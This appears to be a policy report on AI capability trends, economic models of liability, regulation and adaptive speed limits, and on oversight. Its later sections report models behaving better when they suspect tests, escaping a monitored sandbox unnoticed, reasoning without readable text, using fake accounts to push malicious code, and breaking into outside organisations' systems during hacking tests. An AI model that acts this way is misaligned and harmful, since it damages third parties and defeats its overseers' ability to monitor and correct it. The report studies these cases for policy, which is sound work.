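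A small experiment points in the same direction as the main estimate. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a piece of AI training software run faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. This was a pilot with a single task, and making software run faster is the kind of work models do best.

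METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. This weakens the case for controlling the pace with a cap on training compute alone, though the AI systems that help with research need compute too. The findings also show how hard it would be to enforce the SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth. If a regulator had told Anthropic not to improve its models at more than 1.5 times the earlier rate, whether the company complied would have depended on which of METR's analyses the regulator chose.

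A warning may come months after a model crosses a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models. By then, nearly four months had passed since mid-July, about as long as the time horizon takes to double.

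### More users, and agents with access to their accounts

More than a billion people now use AI. Someone who asks one question a week and someone whose agents work all day each count as one user, so revenue may be a better measure of how much people use it. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But revenue also depends on prices, and a few fast-growing companies can dominate the total. Anthropic's growth slowed to about 47% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), though that pace would still increase revenue 4.7-fold over a year.

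Agents that act for individual people are newer. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half. That figure doesn't show how many people still use Muse or how much they let it do. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reported that on 2 December OpenAI opened its own agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send emails and buy things on their own initiative, through accounts the user connects. Such an agent can mistakenly spend someone's money before anybody has read its output.

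Wider use increases the total harm even if the model stays the same. If a model makes one harmful mistake in every million interactions, and people have a billion interactions with it every day, it will make a thousand harmful mistakes a day. If the developer takes a week to notice and fix the problem, the model will have made 7,000. If nothing changes until a new rule takes effect 18 months later, it will have made about 550,000.

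Wide use also makes the fault easier to discover. A tester who tries 10,000 interactions before release has only about a 1% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance would take about 3 million interactions, which the public has in just over four minutes. Even if victims report only one mistake in a thousand, the developer will receive about one report a day. When a fault causes small, recognisable harms, developers therefore learn much more from watching a released model than from testing it beforehand.

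This advantage disappears when one mistake is a disaster, because the first report would arrive after it had happened. At the same level of use, a fault that occurs once in a trillion interactions would show up about every 2.7 years on average, or every 100 days if use grew tenfold. Gradual release helps in both cases, because it limits the damage while the developer is still learning.

### Forecasts of more general AI

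The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported in October that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He proposes, as one test, training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

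Shane Legg, another co-founder, uses a lower standard called "Minimal AGI", meaning an agent that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. On 25 November he put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The two forecasts are compatible, since the lower standard could be met first. Both men know unreleased models well, but they work for a company that benefits when investors expect rapid progress.

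AI researchers as a group have been more cautious. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060. Asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the researchers gave a 50% date of 2116, although the two achievements sound nearly the same. This gap suggests that the answers reflect the wording of the question as much as any settled view of the future. The answers also date from late 2023, before most of the progress that METR has measured.

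Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation would put "full RSI" less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or obstacles could appear. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. He considers progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario in which this happens. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds events far behind the same scenario. Mowshowitz compares how much AI speeds up research, while Naam compares the length of tasks that AI completes at work.

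### Evidence for slower change

Naam compares an extrapolation from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs inside their own companies. The extrapolation implied that by September 2026 the best models should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies real task lengths of about 12 and 9 minutes. The comparison may exaggerate the gap. Naam discusses the objections that the index behind the extrapolation may not be ideal, that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. Even so, only an enormous error in the extrapolation could account for the whole difference.

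Epoch AI found a similar shortfall when it gave six models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models did the tasks to the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The two models in the title had the highest scores on Epoch's index of capabilities.

Uneven reliability may be part of the reason. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly different versions of a question, they averaged 86%. Most of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Unreliability slows businesses that want to hand whole jobs to AI, but it also causes accidents, so it doesn't reduce the need for oversight. It is less of an obstacle to an attacker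 who can try again.

In biology, tests can be a poor measure of real danger. In the UK AI Security Institute's study, novices with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with novices who had only the internet. If a fifth of the internet group had succeeded, for example, just over half of the AI group would have. But following a plan also takes practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 novices in a laboratory, where help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is good evidence against rushing to regulate based on written tests alone. But the models of December 2026 are more than a year newer, so the trial is weaker evidence about them, and a trial of that size could miss a modest benefit.

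The economic effects are also modest so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. He calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". This fits the slow adoption that *AI as Normal Technology* predicts. GDP is a poor measure of AI's effect on hacking, though, because a criminal can use AI to hack before other people adopt it.

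### How one earlier forecast fared

On 14 January 2026, when the longest time horizon on record was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, predicted that the longest at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. She gave a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. By March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was much too low. She guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

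METR's figure in November was 27 hours, close to the original forecast. This doesn't prove the March revision wrong, because METR had changed its tasks and its estimate for Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. But extending METR's trend from March 2025, a doubling every seven months, would have given only about seven hours by November 2026. Careful forecasters using the same data thus differed more than tenfold over less than two years. Disagreement this large favours if-then rules over fixed dates, as long as the tests that trigger the rules still work.

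## What economic models say about acting before or after harm

When careful forecasters differ tenfold about how capable AI will soon be, a government can't wait for them to agree before choosing its controls. Economists have models for controlling risks that nobody can measure well. These models show which facts should decide between acting before harm and acting after it, and when waiting for more evidence is worthwhile, though they can't show whether AI is dangerous.

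### Four conditions for choosing liability or regulation

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, set out the standard comparison. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, named four conditions that determine which of the two controls accidents better:

- whether the authorities or the people creating the risk know more about it
- whether those people could pay for all the harm they might do
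- whether they would actually face a lawsuit
- how much each system costs to run

Shavell concluded that liability suits most everyday accidents, while regulation should directly limit activities with serious hazards to health or the environment.

The first condition mostly favours liability for frontier AI, because developers know their own models best. This advantage is smaller for dangers that neither developers nor governments have discovered. Governments may also know things that developers don't, such as which missing details prevent a terrorist group from making a biological weapon.

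The second and third conditions work together. In a companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumed that a firm facing liability chooses its spending on care, x, to make this total as small as possible:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here x is what the firm spends on care, and p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises. The chance of a lawsuit is q, the harm is h, and y is what the firm owns. A firm that is sued pays min(h, y), the smaller of the harm and what it owns. Society would want the firm to minimise x + p(x) × h. If the firm has a 50% chance of escaping a lawsuit and could pay for only half of the harm, it bears a quarter of the expected damage, so it will take too little care.

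Leading developers could pay for most individual injuries, but almost none could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster. The chance of a lawsuit also varies with the kind of harm. Investigators traced the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's models, but an attack by a criminal using a downloaded model would be much harder to trace. And if a chatbot gives millions of people slightly worse advice, perhaps none of them will lose enough to sue.

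Liability is cheaper to administer because courts act only after an accident, whereas a licensing agency must also review safe models. But there are so few frontier developers that even a thorough agency would cost little compared with the damage from a catastrophe.

Shavell's conditions therefore suggest different controls for different harms. Liability looks suitable when a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, since the developer knows the product and can pay, and the patient knows whom to sue. It looks much weaker for a catastrophe, where the damages could exceed what the developer can pay. If the possible harm grows faster than developers' wealth as AI becomes more capable, more of the risk will need regulation.

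In Shavell's model, the regulator can't tell how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for some and too lenient for others. This problem matters less for frontier AI, because only a handful of companies build it and a regulator could examine each one.

Shavell found that combining liability with a regulatory standard is best when liability works only partly. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need without liability, because the threat of damages will lead the more dangerous firms to exceed it. If firms would hardly ever pay damages, however, liability adds nothing, and firms' precautions depend entirely on the standard.

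### Why a minimum standard can help liability

Shavell's case for combining liability with regulation depends on firms not paying for all the harm they cause. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) gives another reason to combine them. Under a negligence rule, even a firm that can always pay and is always sued may not know in advance how much care a court will require.

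Suppose that a developer thinks a court is equally likely to require $20 million, $60 million or $100 million of safety testing. These illustrative figures show what each choice would cost:

| Spending on testing | Expected accident damage | Total cost to society | Chance of being found negligent | Cost the developer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $72 million | $92 million | 2 in 3 | $68 million |
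| $60 million | $30 million | $90 million | 1 in 3 | $70 million |
| $100 million | $20 million | $120 million | None | $100 million |

Society would do best if the developer spent $60 million, but the developer will spend $20 million and hope for a lenient court. Now suppose a regulator sets a minimum of $30 million, and the developer concludes that no court will accept less, which leaves only the two higher standards possible. Spending $60 million would then cost the developer an expected $75 million, including a 50% chance of paying for the accident damage. Spending only the minimum would certainly be negligent and would cost an expected total of about $91 million. The developer therefore spends $60 million, twice the regulator's minimum.

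An earlier version of the paper (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology so new that firms can't predict the legal standard. Frontier AI is similar because courts have decided few cases about it. Where the standard is well known, firms tend to take slightly too much care to avoid lawsuits, and a regulatory minimum would make that worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later completed the argument by adding a mild assumption.

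Strict liability would also remove this uncertainty, but it would not help with harm that money can't repair. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that combining a safety standard with negligence liability can be best when victims can't receive full compensation, for example because they have died.

### Whether to deploy now or wait

These models take the risk as given, but governments can learn about it. The value of waiting depends on whether society can reverse a deployment and on what would reveal the danger.

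Suppose that a technology brings society 10 in each period if it is safe and costs 100 in each period if it is harmful. There is a 5% chance that it is harmful. The world lasts for two periods, and a benefit in the second counts as much as one in the first. Using the technology for one period, without knowing whether it is safe, is worth on average:

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

In the first case, nobody can reverse the deployment, and society learns after one period whether the technology is safe, even if nobody has used it. Deploying now is worth 2 × 4.5 = 9. Waiting is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, because society then deploys in the second period only if the technology is safe. Waiting gives up 4.5 in the first period but avoids an expected loss of 5 in the second, so it is slightly better even though the technology would probably do good.

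If society can withdraw the technology, deploying now is worth much more. It brings 4.5 in the first period and 9.5 in the second, for a total of 14. The second-period value is higher because society stops using the technology if it proves harmful.

Now assume again that deployment is irreversible, but that people learn the truth only by using the technology. Waiting teaches them nothing, so they face the same gamble a period later, worth 4.5. Deploying now is still worth 9. A trial at one-tenth of full scale does better, if it is certain to reveal any danger:

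- In the first period, the trial is worth a tenth of 4.5, or 0.45.
- If the technology is safe, society deploys it fully in the second period, which adds 0.95 × 10 = 9.5.
- If it is harmful, society is stuck with the trial for another period, at an expected cost of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

The total is 0.45 + 9.5 − 0.5 = 9.45. The table gives the value of each choice under all four combinations of assumptions:

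| | Deploy fully now | Trial at one-tenth scale | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible, time reveals the truth | 9 | 9.45 | 9.5 |
| Irreversible, only use reveals the truth | 9 | 9.45 | 4.5 |
| Reversible, time reveals the truth | 14 | 9.95 | 9.5 |
| Reversible, only use reveals the truth | 14 | 9.95 | 4.5 |

The close results in the first row are sensitive to the numbers. If the chance of harm were 4%, deploying now would be worth 11.2 and waiting only 9.6. But waiting also gives up a lot in this example, because one period is half of the total time. With ten periods, deploying irreversibly now would be worth 45, while waiting for one period would be worth 85.5.

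AI decisions differ in whether they can be reversed and whether their risks can be studied before deployment. A developer can't reverse the publication of a model's weights, but it can reverse a decision to run the model on its own servers. Researchers can look in a laboratory for some dangers, such as knowledge of how to make a weapon, but they may not learn how a chatbot affects students until schools use it.

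### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology whose dangers become clearer with time and whose adoption may be irreversible. The model economy has many sectors, and each can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the model calls a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have already adopted it can't switch back.

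In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come. They assume that people learn this at the same speed however many sectors use the technology, so adopting it early reveals nothing extra about the risk. The best policy in the model is for sectors where misuse would do the least damage to adopt first, and for the rest to follow as confidence grows.

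In one illustration, a disaster has a 20% chance of happening and would take 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is coming falls to about 8%. The best plan reaches full adoption after about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, but after almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

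A better technology should spread more slowly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more powerful technology does more damage when people misuse it. Suppose the technology in the two-period example becomes twice as powerful in the second period, so that it brings a gain of 20 or a loss of 200. Deploying irreversibly now is worth 4.5 + 9 = 13.5, while waiting is worth 0.95 × 20 = 19. The advantage of waiting grows from 0.5 to 5.5 because the largest benefits and the largest losses both come later.

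Of the results from these models, this one most directly supports the view that faster growth in capability calls for more caution. It applies when the damage from a disaster would exceed the technology's benefits. In sectors where the damage would be smaller, faster improvement makes earlier adoption better. Acemoglu and Lensman also acknowledge that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse, and that there is a "huge amount of uncertainty" about the model's inputs.

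In the model, companies left to themselves adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI that spreads disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage that its firms don't bear would correct both problems, but the government would need detailed knowledge of every sector. A simpler policy would ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leave the others free to use it. Both policies act before harm, but they control where people use AI, not how capable developers may make it, so the model supports rules for high-risk uses more directly than it supports a cap on training.

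### Learning from use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans changed the assumption about how people learn of harm. He assumed that if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible uses in which AI is adopted, so adoption in a tenth of them gives a one-in-ten chance.

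Being able to reverse adoption favours moving quickly, sometimes even if AI is expected to do more harm than good at first. If the chance of harm in the two-period example were 12%, one period of use would lose 3.2 on average. But society would then know whether to continue, which is worth 0.88 × 10 = 8.8 in the second period. Deploying is therefore worth 5.6 overall, while never deploying is worth nothing.

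When adoption is irreversible, being able to learn from use makes a government more cautious if it would otherwise have fully adopted AI, because starting small leaves it with less to regret. But a government that would otherwise have rejected AI may now want to try some.

Gans's assumption also lowers the small trial's value from 9.45 to 5.4, well below the 9 from deploying fully now. Under that assumption, a one-tenth trial has only a one-tenth chance of revealing the danger, so society will usually go on to deploy a harmful technology without knowing it. The trial would need more than a 90% chance of revealing the danger to be the better choice. The best scale for a trial under Gans's assumption is 95%, which is worth only 9.01.

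The case for a limited release of an AI model therefore depends on how much people would learn from it, and they would learn less about rare faults than about common ones.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) studied beta testing, in which a developer tries out an AI system before releasing it widely. According to Gans, they compared the value of such tests to the developer and to society. Some economists group beta testing with learning from use, but Gans considers it closer to laboratory research because it needs hardly any adoption. The difference matters because a developer can learn from a small group instead of a wide release only if the results also hold for the public.

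### When the developer learns first

An AI company usually sees evidence about its model before the government does, and may have reasons not to share it. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) asked what a regulator should do when it doesn't know what a company will learn, or how quickly.

The danger is "weak optimism", when a company is confident enough to continue but a regulator with the same evidence would stop. If the company in the two-period example receives all the benefits but bears only a quarter of the losses, it will want to use the technology for another period as long as the chance of harm is below 29%. Society should stop once the chance reaches 9%, so between 9% and 29% the company has an honest reason to continue even though society should stop it.

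Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, economists at MIT, found that a simple rule gives the best worst-case protection. The company pays a fixed fee to take part, then develops the technology without further tax until it reaches a quota. It can stop earlier if it gets bad news, but it must stop at the quota, however optimistic it is. A tax on each further step protects much less well in the worst case, because a company that gets no bad news may keep paying the tax and continue until the possible damage is enormous.

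The regulator can raise the quota later if its own evidence improves. It shouldn't raise the quota just because the company says the technology is safe, since the company would have an incentive to say so even if it weren't.

### A speed limit that adapts to the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by waiting with learning from use. In each period of the model, a company chooses a technology's level, such as how widely to deploy it or how far to develop it. The level can never fall. Higher levels bring society larger gains if the technology is good and larger losses if it is bad.

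Both the company and the regulator may learn as the level rises and as time passes. The two kinds of learning can depend on each other, as when a side effect appears only after many people have used a product for several years. The company knows at least as much as the regulator and weighs gains more heavily relative to losses than society does. The regulator may use any taxes, subsidies or bans and base them on everything the company has done so far.

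The rule that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend is an *adaptive speed limit*, which works like this:

1. The regulator works out what level it would choose in each period if it controlled the technology itself, using only its own evidence and allowing for what it may learn later.
2. It makes that level the cap for the period.
3. The company may choose any level up to the cap without paying a tax, but may not go above it.
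4. As evidence arrives, the regulator updates the cap. Good news lets the cap rise faster. Bad news can hold it where it is but can't lower it, because the technology can't be undone.

In the two-period example, suppose that deployment is irreversible, that only use can reveal whether it is harmful, and that one-tenth of full scale is the smallest trial that provides any information. The cap would be one-tenth in the first period. In the second, it would rise to full scale if the trial found no harm and otherwise stay at one-tenth.

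Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no other rule gives society a better worst-case result, whatever the company might learn and however much it favours gains over losses. The first part of the argument is that the company may know no more than the regulator. In that case, no rule can do better than the regulator's own best plan, which is worth 9.45 in the example, so no rule can guarantee more than that.

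The other part shows that the speed limit never does worse on average. If the company goes up to the limit, society gets exactly what the regulator planned. If the company stays below it, its reason for holding back applies even more strongly to society. For example, if the company privately learns that the chance of harm is 40%, it expects to lose 4 from a period of full deployment, while society would lose 34. The company may also hold back because it expects to learn more soon and wants to keep the option to stop. That option is worth at least as much to society, because society has more to lose. Most of the proof shows that this remains true over many periods.

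A rule with a good worst case can still lead to losses in other cases. If the company already knows that the technology is safe but the regulator doesn't, the cap delays nine-tenths of the deployment and society loses 9 in the first period. A government that thought this was likely and the possible harm was small might reasonably prefer a looser rule.

The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep to its rule. Other rules can match the speed limit's guarantee, for example by adding payments to the company. But Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only one of these rules that the regulator would never have a clear reason to replace later. The regulator has a clear reason if some new rule would do at least as well whatever the company knows and wants, and better in at least one case.

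Any other rule with the same guarantee must have the same cap and let the company reach it without a net penalty, so it can differ only in how it rewards or charges the company below the cap. If the rule pays the company extra for reaching the cap, the regulator will later want to cancel that reward, because without it the company is more likely to stop early when it gets bad news, which is good for society. The company expects this and won't trust the promise. Koh and Sanguanmoo work backwards from the final period, removing such payments until only the cap remains.

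The cap therefore has to change as evidence comes in. If a government promised to hold a cap for five years whatever happened, but learned after one year that the technology was safe, it would have an obvious reason to break its promise. The results also hold if people can use the extra time to reduce the danger, for instance by developing vaccines or safety methods. Going slowly is more valuable in that case.

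### What a real speed limit would need

The theorems justify a form of rule but don't determine how strict it should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that governments may still be "some distance from warranting any policy action", and they consider the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight. The SAFE AI Act's bounds on capability growth resemble a speed limit, but the theorems would support those bounds only if CAISI updated them as it learned.

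A regulator must also be able to measure the level of the technology, which everyone can see in the model. For AI, the level might mean capability, number of users or computing power, and efficiency gains make computing power an unreliable measure of the other two. If the regulator caps the wrong quantity, the company can stay within the limit while the danger grows.

The cap must also be enforceable. In the model, the company faces an infinite penalty for exceeding the cap, so it never does. A real company might risk a fine, especially if it could use an AI system internally without anyone outside noticing. Limits built into chips would come closer to the model's assumption than fines would, if engineers can make them work.

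The model assumes that the regulator wants what is best for society, but real regulators may not. The freedom to adjust the cap makes the rule work well under a good regulator, but it also gives a bad one more power. A regulator that came to share the company's view and counted a loss of 100 as only 25 would value full deployment at 16.5 and the trial at 10.2, so it would set no effective cap. An official who feared blame for accidents more than blame for lost benefits would set the cap too low.

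Limiting the speed of deployment mainly delays the benefits when society can quickly reverse the deployment. Such limits therefore make most sense for irreversible steps, such as publishing the weights of a model with dangerous skills.

Finally, the model has only one company, and the regulator can control it. Suppose a rival in another country deploys the same technology straight away. If any harm would fall only on the rival's own users, as it might with a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, the regulator can learn from their experience, and waiting is worth 9.5 even when only use reveals the truth. But if the harm would spread across borders, as an engineered virus would, a national cap reduces only the country's own contribution to the risk, not the rival's, and the country gives up some of the benefits in the meantime.

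## Whether overseers can still see what AI systems do

A speed limit that adapts to the evidence works only if the regulator can get that evidence. After-the-fact oversight also depends on evidence, because someone has to notice a harm, understand its cause and trace it to a developer. In 2026, government testers found the newest models harder to test and monitor, and two leading companies learned late that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

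### Tests of models that suspect a test

Before a model's release, developers and government bodies run *alignment evaluations*, which put the model in situations where it could misbehave and record what it does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran these evaluations on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

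Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence about real use if a model behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 test scenarios. If the scenarios resemble real use, the testers can be about 95% confident that the model would misbehave less than 0.3% of the time. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of the scenarios, and behaves better when it does, only the other 40 are good evidence about real use. With 40 clean results, the testers can't rule out a misbehaviour rate as high as 7% at the same confidence level.

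A model can suspect it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the model should act the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. It is unclear how well Claude manages this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's own scores for Mythos 5.2. On a plain reading, they show that awareness of a test affected some concrete choice in 43% of the audit records, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

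Older experiments suggest that awareness of being tested can make models behave better. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, described work in which removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding it had the opposite effect. Models also don't always mention that they suspect a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, cites AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified 72% and disclosed its awareness in 11%. Testers who rely on models to mention the test will therefore miss most cases.

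The most important comparison is between how often Mythos 5.2 suspects a test during testing and how often it does so when working for customers. If the rates were the same, its test results would be a fairly good guide to its ordinary behaviour. The 96% figure covers only tests, so it can't show whether they are. Constant suspicion would itself be dangerous, because a model that mistakes real people for part of an exercise may treat them recklessly.

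Something like this happened in July 2026, in a hacking test that AISI ran. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, according to AISI (2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Bad test results are therefore still largely informative, although good ones have become harder to interpret.

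Newer Claude models behaved better in similar tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI, the two organisations that studied the problem, disagree about whether training had improved the models or the models had recognised the test. When Anthropic replicated one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. An official deciding whether to license one of these models would have to choose between these explanations without agreement among specialists.

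### Whether monitors can keep up

Watching models in use could make up for weak tests. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. It is now common for one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes as it works.

In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examined the future of this kind of oversight through a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, universities and non-governmental organisations. It found that existing methods for auditing models, monitoring them and investigating incidents largely worked for the systems of the time. But these methods relied on features that further development could remove, such as reasoning in text that people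 can read, and newer methods weren't mature enough to replace them. Developers don't routinely track many of these features, so some oversight could disappear without anyone noticing.

The experts disagreed about how much harm a developer can prevent by monitoring actions alone, and about how much tests that tempt a model to misbehave show. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues therefore present their central conclusion in *Loss of Oversight* as a conditional forecast that the foundations of oversight are "likely to erode, absent effective intervention". They want developers to measure and report changes in how easy their models are to oversee, and to design models so that oversight remains possible.

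By December the forecast was coming true. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported that many of the features that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to a Chinese news account of the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models that AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. As models become able to do more without writing anything down, their written reasoning reveals less.

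The other example is a simulated test of whether models could leave a restricted environment unnoticed. In the least protected version of the test, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. These figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because AISI tested a pre-release version without its safeguards and the monitor couldn't read the model's reasoning. The monitor also caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

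### When people noticed the incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face shows how this works outside a simulation. Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough detail to reconstruct when each incident happened and when somebody noticed it.

| Incident | When it happened | When someone noticed | Who noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July; OpenAI found its own connection on 20 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
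| Claude models break into the systems of three organisations | From April | 24 July | Anthropic | 30 July |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | Anthropic | 9 September |
| Claude Mythos 5 targets a real software developer | July | July | AISI | 4 August |

All of these incidents occurred during tests of hacking ability, in which the testers had deliberately left out some of the usual safeguards.

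OpenAI had warnings well before July. In late May an internal team saw agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about activity that staff traced to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, the company took a compromised internal service offline and fixed several weaknesses. It resumed the tests on 7 July. The models reached the public internet the next day and ran their first commands on Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

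Hugging Face noticed the intruder and stopped it, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI didn't know either, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about agents' activity on its own systems. That activity had played no part in the break-in, but while investigating it, OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and connected its models to the attack on 20 July. OpenAI therefore learned what its models had done nine days after the break-in began, and only because their other activity had triggered an alert.

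Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, with the benefit of hindsight, "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. Hindsight does make warnings look clearer, but OpenAI had noticed the activity before the break-in without understanding its importance. The June alert came two weeks before the break-in, and the staff who investigated it had already found agents using the network in ways they weren't supposed to.

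Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and identified three incidents the next day. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for at least 12 weeks because nobody had looked. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that it notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two that it could reach had not detected the break-ins. The fourth incident took at least six months to find, and Infosecurity Magazine dates its disclosure to 9 September.

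These delays count against oversight that waits for someone to report harm, but the same events also provide evidence for it. One company's disclosure led another to check its records and publish what it found. Axios reports that Meta also said in the weeks after the attack that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

### Explaining the incidents and tracing them to a developer

In August, Anthropic could investigate events from January because it had kept the records. Its first review covered about 141,000 test runs. It then searched roughly 481 million records, using a simple first scan to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to read. A person reading one record a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read them all, so AI makes possible a review that people couldn't do alone. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

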